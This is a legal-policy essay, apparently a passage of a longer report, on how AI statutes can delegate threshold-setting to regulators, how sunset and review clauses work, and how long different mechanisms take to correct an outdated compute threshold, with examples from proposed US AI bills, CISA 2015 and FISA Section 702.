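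Suppose a statute requires safety tests before "deployment" but does not define the word, and a developer uses a powerful model only inside the company. The regulator decides that internal use counts as deployment. Before 2024, a court might have upheld that reading as one of several reasonable ones. Now the court would choose the best reading itself, and the regulator could lose after relying on its own reading for years.

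Congress can still give an agency discretion. The Court said that when a statute does this, judges should identify the limits of the power and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. It cited, as an example, a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report a "substantial safety hazard", as the regulator defines that term. An AI law could do the same by requiring tests before "deployment, as defined by regulations of the Secretary".

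Two rulings on overtime pay show the limits of a regulator's delegated authority. American law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime, with those terms "defined and delimited" by the Labor Department. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that this wording allowed the department to include a minimum salary in the test for exemption. Two months later, a federal court in Texas struck down a newer rule because it raised the minimum so high that salary largely displaced the statute's focus on what employees do. The court also rejected the rule's automatic increases every three years.

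A regulator could make the same mistake with compute. If Congress defined frontier models by their dangerous abilities, a court might accept a compute threshold as a way to identify them, but not one that covered hundreds of harmless models. A legislature that wants a number to decide coverage should put it in the statute and authorize the regulator to change it. Any schedule for raising the number automatically would also be safer in the statute than in a rule.

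A legislature that wants to give a regulator very broad powers needs to say so especially clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an old and rarely used clause did not authorize the EPA to require a major shift in electricity generation. A court would probably be equally reluctant to let an agency halt the release of AI models under a general power to take "appropriate measures".

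### A sample delegation

The following clause would let a regulator adjust a threshold without handing over the whole definition:

> (a) This section keeps the testing duties in this Act on models that could cause catastrophic harm as training methods change. (b) "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the Secretary sets another amount by regulation under this section. (c) The Secretary may raise or lower the amount by no more than a factor of ten in any year, and may not use this section to create a new duty. (d) The Secretary shall consider the measured abilities of models above and below the amount, the compute that developers need to reach those abilities, and the cost of compliance. (e) By March 1 each year, the Secretary shall decide whether to raise, lower or keep the amount, publish the decision and the evidence for it, and send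 both to Congress. (f) A higher amount takes effect on publication, and a lower amount takes effect at least 90 days after publication.

Paragraph (b) gives the discretion expressly, so a court would not have to infer it. Judges could check the decision against the purpose and factors, and under paragraph (c) Congress still makes the most important choice, which is what developers must do. Paragraph (e) adds the yearly published decision that the EU's AI Act lacks, and Congress could ask about the evidence at a hearing.

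Under the clause, a developer planning a training run could not be sure that today's threshold would still apply when the run ended. The annual limit and the 90 days' notice reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Congress could also make the power to change the threshold expire after a few years.

The original FRONTIER Act contains a similar but flawed clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the bill on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision.

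But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. The same section requires the thresholds to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithms. If better algorithms made a smaller model dangerous, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold to meet this requirement, but would have no power to do so.

Any change also could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. Since every change would remove duties, this delay would only prolong work that the regulator had already decided was unnecessary. A delay makes more sense for rules that impose new duties, because companies need time to prepare.

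The July text contains other mistakes that the regulator could not correct. It defines an "affiliate" as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns an AI developer directly, so the parent's revenue might not count toward the developer's size. The regulator's listed rulemaking powers do not include redefining the term. The clause on thresholds also refers to lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered. A court could probably work out which definitions the clause means, but fixing the definition of "affiliate" might take another act of Congress.

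### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members had three serious bills on frontier models to choose from, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and asked experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The full discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. He had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on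 its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
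| What the regulator decides | Safety standards that models must meet, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow | Whether to approve each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
| What must happen before release | Models must meet the standards | The developer needs approval | No general approval |
| Power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | The government can refuse approval | The government can block dangerous models |

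Under the SAFE AI Act, Congress itself would require government staff to test models before a company uses them internally or releases them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The regulator would write the standards, so it could correct most of the technical detail, but it would also decide a great deal of policy.

The largest grant of power would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, make a company accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could use this power to respond to a danger that no legislature can describe in advance. But Congress should at least say what evidence would justify using it, since a court is likely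 to look closely at such a large decision, and the whole industry would have an interest in challenging it.

The MONITOR Act handles timing differently. A slow regulator delays a product under a licensing system, because the developer must wait for approval, but lets it through under a system where the government can only block releases. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is overloaded, but it gives developers a strong reason to lobby for quick approvals and makes understaffing a serious problem for everyone.

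The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to outside assessors. The July version would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to get assessments from organizations licensed by the Under Secretary. Each organization would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could revoke an organization's license if new technology had made its methods obsolete. Testing methods could then change without a new rule each time, and several organizations could try different ones.

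Under the July bill, these private assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and, if so, the developer's precautions are adequate. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but deciding how much medical progress would justify that risk is a political question. Congress or an accountable official should set at least the outer limits of acceptable risk.

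### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times as large by the end of that delay.

The sponsors' release does not explain the wait, but the rulemaking procedure accounts for much of it. If staff took six months to hire experts and draft standards, followed by 60 days of comments and six months of revision, they would be at month 14. One 90-day White House review and a 30-day waiting period would take them to month 18, leaving no time for a second review. That would be fast for an important rule, judging by GAO's averages.

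The regulator would also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the audits and evaluations in a proposal from OpenAI depend on methods that do not yet exist. Setting an earlier date would not produce them, as the EU found with its standards for high-risk AI.

The July FRONTIER Act was much more ambitious. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes three rulemakings, each due within 180 days. A 60-day comment period and a single 90-day review would leave the Under Secretary 30 days to set up an office, write the proposal and answer the comments. Agencies often miss such deadlines. By July 2014, four years after the Dodd-Frank financial reform became law, 280 of its rulemaking deadlines had passed and regulators had missed 127 of them, according to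 the law firm Davis Polk.

The July bill limits the damage from a late rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment or 90 days after they first qualified, whichever came later. The bill itself lists what the framework must contain, so developers could comply even without the regulator's minimum requirements. BillTrack50 also describes emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, which would not depend on the framework rules. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for violating such an order at up to $10 million.

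The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, including the power to halt a model. But for most of the first 18 months, the Secretary would lack the standards and evaluators needed to decide which models to halt. CAISI's existing tests could help. According to the CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let CAISI test frontier models before deployment, and Anthropic and OpenAI updated earlier agreements. However, these agreements are voluntary, and a company in a dispute with the government could withdraw.

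A phased start would be better than one date for almost everything. Developers could begin reporting incidents and giving evaluators access after 90 days, since neither duty needs a finished safety standard. The standards could follow at 18 months, or sooner for dangers that CAISI already knows how to test. To let the regulator move faster, the statute could allow interim final rules for the first set of standards and require the regulator to answer comments within a year. The July FRONTIER Act requires all rules under it to follow the usual procedure. That procedure includes the good-cause exception, but the agency would have to defend each use of it in court.

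### Industry influence and unelected power

AI companies might capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Evidence from ordinary rulemaking makes this a serious concern. Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies changed final rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other groups asked for. The reason may just be that businesses sent more detailed comments, but a small office that depends on AI developers for facts would be open to the same influence.

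Companies can still influence the technical detail when Congress writes it. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company said it would revise the draft after critics objected. The draft became public through a leak to *Politico*. When an agency makes rules through notice and comment, by contrast, it usually puts companies' written requests on a public record and has to answer the significant ones.

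Another risk is that private assessors will be lenient, because the developers they assess can be their customers. The July FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, but it lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Assessors would have to disclose their funding. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, GAO would also report every year on auditors' independence. A stronger safeguard would be for the regulator to assign assessors and collect the fees, so that an assessor could not win business by being lenient.

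The objection to unelected power is strongest where a rule decides who bears a risk. Voters cannot remove an Under Secretary, and under the July bill the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint one, without a Senate vote. Congress could still hold hearings, cut the budget or pass a resolution to cancel a rule, but the resolution would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Limits that Congress sets in advance are more reliable. A regulator that may only adjust a number within a range chosen by elected members has far less power than one that may write any standard it finds necessary.

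### Reversal by a new administration

Delegated rules can change direction after an election, and sometimes without one, because an administration can tighten or drop its demands quickly. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the White House told Congress in its AI policy framework not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Less than three months later, the administration had moved toward more oversight of frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, a White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

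Such reversals can continue for years, as they did with federal rules on internet service. The Federal Communications Commission put broadband providers under stricter regulation in 2015, reversed this in 2017 and restored it in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, held that the statute did not allow the stricter regulation. Settling the statute's meaning made the rules more certain by making further changes harder, but it also means that only Congress can correct the result.

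A legislature that wants rules that can change has to accept some risk that they will be reversed. It can limit the damage by putting the minimum duties in the statute and writing that the regulator "shall", rather than "may", issue standards. If the regulator then does nothing, affected people may be able to sue. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave state laws in force if a later administration weakened the federal rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws.

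If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would begin in September 2028, about four months before the next presidential term. A new president might inherit standards that had barely taken effect and that few companies yet had a stake in keeping.

### Experts inside the regulator

A legislature that delegates because it lacks experts gains little if the regulator lacks them too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates the office of the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, then gives it a long list of rules to write. The Under Secretary would also have to judge whether an assessor's tests still worked. The bill lets the office form expert panels to advise on licenses, but if the experts disagreed, someone on its own staff would have to decide.

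A regulator built on CAISI would not have to start from nothing. A draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Separate bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. Neither proposal would by itself provide enough staff. Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI's predecessor for 2024, less than half of what the old Office of Technology Assessment would cost today.

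Britain has spent much more on its AI Security Institute, which in 2025 reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised technical jobs that year at about £65,000 to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. The institute tests models and publishes research but does not make binding rules, so even this staff does not have to do all the work the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI.

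Pay is a particular problem in the United States. In 2026 most federal employees on the standard pay scale could earn no more than $197,200, and leading AI companies can offer researchers several times that. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the banking regulators pay more than the standard scale because they compete with Wall Street for staff. Congress could give an AI regulator the same freedom and let it charge large developers fees to cover the cost. The fees would need safeguards to keep developers from gaining influence over the regulator's budget.

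With outside assessors, the regulator would need fewer experts of its own, but it would still need a few very good ones to notice when an assessor's report was wrong. The SAFE AI Act would require many more, because its evaluators would work inside every covered company. Each evaluator would have to stay for years to learn how the company trains its models, and that company would be well placed to hire them away. A drafter who chooses government testing should therefore put the hiring authority, the pay and a limit on evaluators moving to regulated companies in the same bill as the duties.

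## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Congress can limit a new regulator's power with a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless Congress renews it. A review clause only requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date, and the law stays in force whatever the review finds.

### What expires, and who has to win a vote

Temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts, as Gersen explains in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A permanent law continues until its opponents win the votes to repeal it, while a temporary law ends unless its supporters win the votes to extend it. During a debate on customs duties in the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a law with no end date. They can also block the renewal of a law that has one. In today's Senate, so can 41 members, or a committee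 chair who won't take up the bill.

An end date can apply to a whole law, to one power or to one number.

| Type of clause | If Congress does nothing | Who has to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The whole law expires | All its duties and protections end | Supporters of the law |
| One power expires, such as halting a release | The power ends and the other duties continue | Supporters of the power |
| One number expires, such as a compute threshold | The replacement named in the law applies | Anyone who dislikes the replacement |
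| Review clause | The law continues unchanged | Anyone who wants a change |

If a sunset clause applies to a numerical threshold, the law needs to specify what will replace that threshold. If a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP expired without a replacement, a court might have to decide whether the law now covered every model or none.

What replaces an expiring law or power also matters. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that applies if it expires, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. If a testing duty expires in a country with no other AI law, a senator who is content with no law can demand major concessions for a renewal vote, while one who fears having no law may accept a badly written renewal. The drafter can change this bargain by choosing what applies after the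 deadline.

### Learning, lobbying and compliance

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators' first judgments about such risks are often wrong. When the first judgment is probably right, a permanent law is better. An end date gives legislators a fixed occasion to use what they have learned since. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding in this way, writing that it would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and give opponents a regular chance to warn the public.

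Gersen objects that a later Congress can repeal a clearly bad law without relying on a sunset clause. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was meant to last five years, but Congress repealed it after three. Legislators may also examine a renewal less closely than a new bill.

A temporary law is probably easier to pass the first time, because its opponents concede less. Its supporters then have to win another vote each time it is due to expire. But supporters of a permanent law also have to keep defending it against repeal or amendment, so Gersen concludes that neither type of law inherently takes more effort.

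An interest group should spend less to obtain a temporary law than a permanent one, because the temporary law is worth less to it. If a law is worth v a year to the group, and the group values each year at δ times the year before, a permanent law is worth v / (1 − δ). A law that lasts n years and is never renewed is worth a fraction 1 − δⁿ of that. With δ at 0.9, a three-year law is worth 27% as much as a permanent one, and a ten-year law 65%. But the group has to lobby again before each deadline to keep a temporary law, and Gersen notes that several short deals may benefit legislators more in total than one long one.

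The same math applies to a company deciding how to comply. Suppose an automated testing system costs $4 million and saves $1 million a year compared with testing by hand. If the law expires after three years, the savings are worth $2.7 million, so the company would keep testing by hand. If the law were permanent, they would be worth $10 million. The company would build the system if it saw more than about an 18% chance that Congress would make the law permanent after three years. An end date therefore discourages investment most when companies seriously doubt that the law will be renewed.

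Ginsburg et al. list two further drawbacks of temporary law. A company may have to pay to change its practices when the law starts and again when it ends. Legislators may also write a worse law because they take less care over a text they expect to replace.

### Whether legislatures learn anything by the deadline

Legal scholars have debated temporary laws more than they have tested them. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) described a shortage of empirical studies. The study itself, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018), used several methods to examine how far temporary laws serve as experiments that improve regulation.

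A legislature may also set an end date without intending to test the law. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) distinguishes the use of end dates as a regulatory tool from their political uses. For example, Congress set the 2001 US tax cuts to expire after ten years mainly to satisfy Senate budget rules. One way to tell whether an AI bill's end date is meant as a test is to check whether the bill requires anyone to collect data from the start.

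American states ran the largest trial of scheduled expiry. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. These laws set dates on which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Gersen says half the states followed, while Richard Kearney, in a 1990 survey, counted 36 that had adopted such laws, 12 of which had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took agencies and committees a lot of time, and the benefits seemed uncertain.

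The evidence on results is mixed. Guido Calabresi thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that states would probably have repealed anyway. A study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman found that legislators examined agencies more as they used the process more.

Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years. The commission reports that the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright since 1977 and adopted about 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. The adoption rate suggests that the reviews affect the text of renewals, though neither figure shows what Texas would have done without end dates.

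Even Texas has missed a sunset deadline. In 2017 its legislature ended its session without renewing the agency that licenses doctors, after the bill got caught up in disputes over property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session.

Kysar (2011) argues that end dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Britain's Coronavirus Act supports this view. In September 2020, the House of Commons renewed the act's emergency powers by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate. Members could only accept or reject the powers as a whole, so evidence against any one power was of little use.

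The history of a US surveillance power suggests that an end date helps when new information arrives. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records, and Congress renewed that power several times without stopping the secret bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden's leak, not a scheduled review, revealed the program in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, the deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

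### A cybersecurity law kept alive by short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. Congress set it to expire on September 30, 2025, the last day of the federal budget year, when Congress is usually busy trying to keep the government open.

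Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously to extend it through 2035 with selected changes. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked any long extension that lacks an amendment on a separate subject, stopping officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The expiry date gave Paul leverage he would not have had if the law were permanent.

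The cyber information-sharing law lapsed during the government shutdown of fall 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions in spending bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports "a handful". The latest extension ends on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again.

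These extensions postponed the law's expiration but did not change its 2015 definitions. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the definitions could cover much of what AI requires. Daniel would still like to add attacks that use distillation to copy a company's model, and wants a medium-length extension to give Congress time to update the text. Business groups want a single ten-year extension through the annual defense bill, as Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. If Congress grants this without changing the definitions, the 2015 versions will apply until the mid-2030s.

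The lapses seem to have done only modest harm so far. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is one person's impression, and the association's members already had sharing arrangements before the lapses.

### A surveillance power that expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with people in the United States. Congress passed it in 2008 and has faced four renewal deadlines since.

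| Deadline | What Congress did | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Copied |
| End of 2017 | Passed a short extension, then renewed it for six years | Modest limits on FBI searches |
| End of 2023 | Passed a short extension, then renewed it for two years | Tighter limits on FBI searches, but more companies covered |
| April 2026 | Moved the deadline to June 12, then let it pass | No agreement |

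In the 2024 renewal, Congress tightened the FBI's rules for searching the data for Americans, in response to court opinions and oversight reports showing that the FBI had repeatedly broken them. An amendment that would have required a warrant for those searches failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

In 2026, a procedural vote on extending the FISA surveillance program failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On June 11, the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The surveillance power then expired for the first time. The immediate cause was partly a personnel dispute. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead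 the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

Collection continued because a court approves it each year and the law lets it run until that approval expires, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The current approval ends on March 17, 2027. This fallback protected a program that the government credits with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, but it also removed most of the pressure to reach a deal. By mid-July the urgency had faded, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

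In November, supporters of Section 702 tried to attach its renewal to the defense bill before the new Congress arrived (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed any renewal without major reforms. On December 8, Matishak reported that a year-end package might include a renewal, but Section 702 was still expired.

### The three-year limits in the Great American AI Act

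Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft's main safety duties for developers would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

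It would have been sensible for the federal duties and the protection from state laws to expire together. If Congress had then failed to act, developers would have lost that protection and safety advocates would have lost the federal duties, so each side would have had a reason to negotiate. If only the federal duties had expired, developers could have blocked a renewal and been free of both federal and state rules.

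Three years still leaves little time to learn. Outside assessors would have audited each developer twice a year, or at most six times before the deadline. If the regulator had needed a year to license the assessors, there would have been time for only four audits of each developer.

House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its limit on state laws did not last, since none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. The draft would also have extended CISA 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Including the extension could have won votes for the AI bill, but it would also have made a popular renewal depend on a disputed bill.

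### Review dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no general end date. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to check every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate, among other things, whether to add whole new areas of high-risk use. It must also report on the entire act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that.

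The postponement of the high-risk duties weakens this schedule. Under the original review dates, the 2028 evaluation could draw on eight months of experience with the duties for listed uses such as hiring, but none with those for AI in products such as toys, which start on the day the evaluation is due. A review date counted from the start of the duties would move with them.

The Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. The Commission must report on the power before the five years end. Opponents must win a vote in either institution to stop the renewal.

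### Choosing an interval

Suppose Congress passes a law in March 2027 that requires developers to test frontier models for biological weapons risks before release. A renewal based on evidence would need time for four steps:

1. Developers prepare for six months and start testing in September 2027.
2. The regulator collects 18 months of results, until March 2029.
3. An outside body evaluates them by September 2029.
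4. Congress spends a year on hearings, drafting and votes, until September 2030.

This takes three and a half years. A two-year limit would expire in March 2029, before anyone had evaluated the results. A three-year limit would leave Congress only six months to act on them.

September 2030 is a bad sunset date because it falls at the end of the budget year and just before the midterm elections. June 30, 2031, would work better because the Congress that receives the evaluation would have more than 15 months to act on it, and the next Congress would have almost six more months.

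The compute threshold will need updating before the law comes up for renewal. If a regulator does this, Congress can use the renewal debate to consider whether the testing duty works.

Drafters also need to decide whether the duty should expire at all. Let p be the chance that the duty turns out to be a mistake, B the harm of keeping a bad duty, and G the harm of losing a good one. If Congress is equally likely to do nothing under either kind of clause, an end date is better when

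pB > (1 − p)G.

If a duty has a 30% chance of being bad, an end date makes sense only if losing a good duty would do less than about 43% as much harm as keeping a bad one. These values are guesses, but writing them down makes the sponsors' assumptions easier to question.

A short lapse in an incident-reporting duty does limited harm, because developers can file late reports once the duty returns. A bad reporting duty also does little harm, so a review clause is usually enough. Even a month's lapse in a requirement to test models before release could be serious, because a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model in that time, and no later law could recall every copy. An end date is easier to justify for a power to halt releases, because an official could do great damage by misusing that power.

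### A clause for when Congress does not vote

The following clause divides the safety law into parts, in case Congress misses the deadline:

> (a) Except as provided in paragraph (c), section 5 expires on June 30, 2031. (b) By September 30, 2029, the Comptroller General shall publish an evaluation of section 5 that identifies any wording that developers, evaluators or courts have read in conflicting ways and proposes replacement text. (c) If no Act extending, replacing or repealing section 5 has become law by June 30, 2031, (1) the power to halt a release ends on that date; (2) the duty to test models before release continues for 12 months and then ends; and (3) the duties to report incidents and keep records continue until repealed. (d) The end of a duty does not affect penalties for violations that occurred while it was in force.

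Paragraph (b) asks the head of the Government Accountability Office for replacement text because legislators in a hurry tend to copy the old wording. Under paragraph (c), supporters of the law lose its strongest power immediately, while developers have to keep testing for another year, so neither side gets everything it wants by stalling. The second deadline falls within the same Congress, so the members who missed the first one must deal with it.

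The fallback depends on whether a new law exists, not on whether the House or Senate has voted. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot change people's legal rights by its own vote, so courts might strike down a clause triggered by such a vote.

Congress could guarantee a vote on renewal so that a single committee chair could not hold it up. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes such procedures, which can remove the threat of a filibuster. However, the House and Senate each control their own rules and could later set the guarantee aside.

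Canada has long had such a fallback for its banks, whose authority to do business expires every few years unless Parliament renews it. The government can extend the deadline by up to six months. If Parliament is dissolved shortly before the deadline, banks can keep operating until 180 days after the next Parliament first meets.

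## How long each mechanism takes to correct an outdated rule

A sunset or review date settles when lawmakers will look at a law again, but a corrected rule may not bind anyone until years later. Correction time runs from the moment a legal rule stops fitting the technology to the moment a corrected rule binds. It has four parts:

correction time = noticing + deciding + procedure + wait

Noticing ends when someone with the power to act learns of the problem. Deciding ends when they settle on a change. Procedure covers the formal steps up to signature or publication, and the wait lasts from then until companies have to comply.

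### Six ways to fix one threshold

Suppose a federal law requires testing of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer finds a more efficient training method and uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as dangerous as those the law covers. The law doesn't apply to this model, so the threshold has to come down. The time each mechanism takes to lower it is counted from the day the model's training ends.

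Officials might take one month to notice a new method if the developer publishes its compute and test results. If the developer keeps them secret, officials may learn of the method only when someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. In Epoch AI's tests of hacking ability, open-weight models took six to seven months to catch up, so the slow case is seven months.

The other figures are also assumptions, some based on real cases. Each sum lists the months for noticing, deciding, procedure and waiting, in that order.

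1. For a new statute, the fast case is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 months and the slow case is 7 + 12 + 24 + 18 = 61. New York amended its RAISE Act in about three months. The 24 months assume that a bill dies at the end of one Congress and its sponsors start again in the next.
2. For a commission followed by a statute, the range is 1 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 17 to 7 + 42 + 24 + 18 = 91. Deciding includes 1 to 12 months to appoint the commission and 9 to 30 months for its report, roughly what California's working group and the federal AI commission took.
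3. For notice and comment, the range is 1 + 3 + 9 + 1 = 14 to 7 + 6 + 18 + 6 = 37. Deciding and procedure together take one year in the fast case, about the shortest time in GAO's 2009 sample. The slow case uses half of GAO's four-year average, because changing one number takes less analysis than most rules. With the full average, the slow total would be 61.
4. For an interim final rule, the range is 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 to 7 + 12 + 4 + 3 = 26. The slow procedure allows a month for drafting and a 90-day White House review.
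5. For a yearly review by an agency that can only recommend changes, the range is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 to 12 + 6 + 24 + 18 = 60. In the slow case, the method appears just after one review and nobody acts before the next.
6. For a sunset after four years, the range is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 to 7 + 41 + 12 + 18 = 78. In the fast case, the method appears six months before the deadline. In the slow case, it appears as the law begins, and Congress passes a year of short extensions before it changes the text.

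The third and fourth calculations also assume that the law lets a regulator lower the threshold and that no court suspends the new rule. Few corrections are slow at every stage, so the slow totals are upper limits for planning, not forecasts.

A legislature that already agrees on a change can act faster than an agency using notice and comment, because the legislature doesn't have to take comments or answer objections. Delegation helps most when the legislature is slow, as Congress has been with AI bills in 2026.

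A review that only produces recommendations barely changes how long a correction takes, because the legislature still has to pass a statute. In SB 53, California replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's coverage with this kind of review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On the assumptions above, the change lengthened the slow case from about three years to five.

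California could take 23 months to correct the rule even if every official met every deadline. Suppose the cheaper method became known in February 2027, just after the first yearly review, and legislators waited for the next report. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists that report as due on January 1, 2028. An ordinary bill passed in September 2028 would take effect on January 1, 2029.

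The new number also becomes outdated before it takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that is right when drafters choose it will be too high by a factor of 3ᵗ when it binds t years later. The slow statute spends 42 months in procedure and waiting, so its threshold would be too high by a factor of about 47. The slow interim final rule spends seven months, so the factor would be about 1.9. Drafters should therefore choose a number that suits the date the rule will bind.

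### A fast procedure after a slow decision

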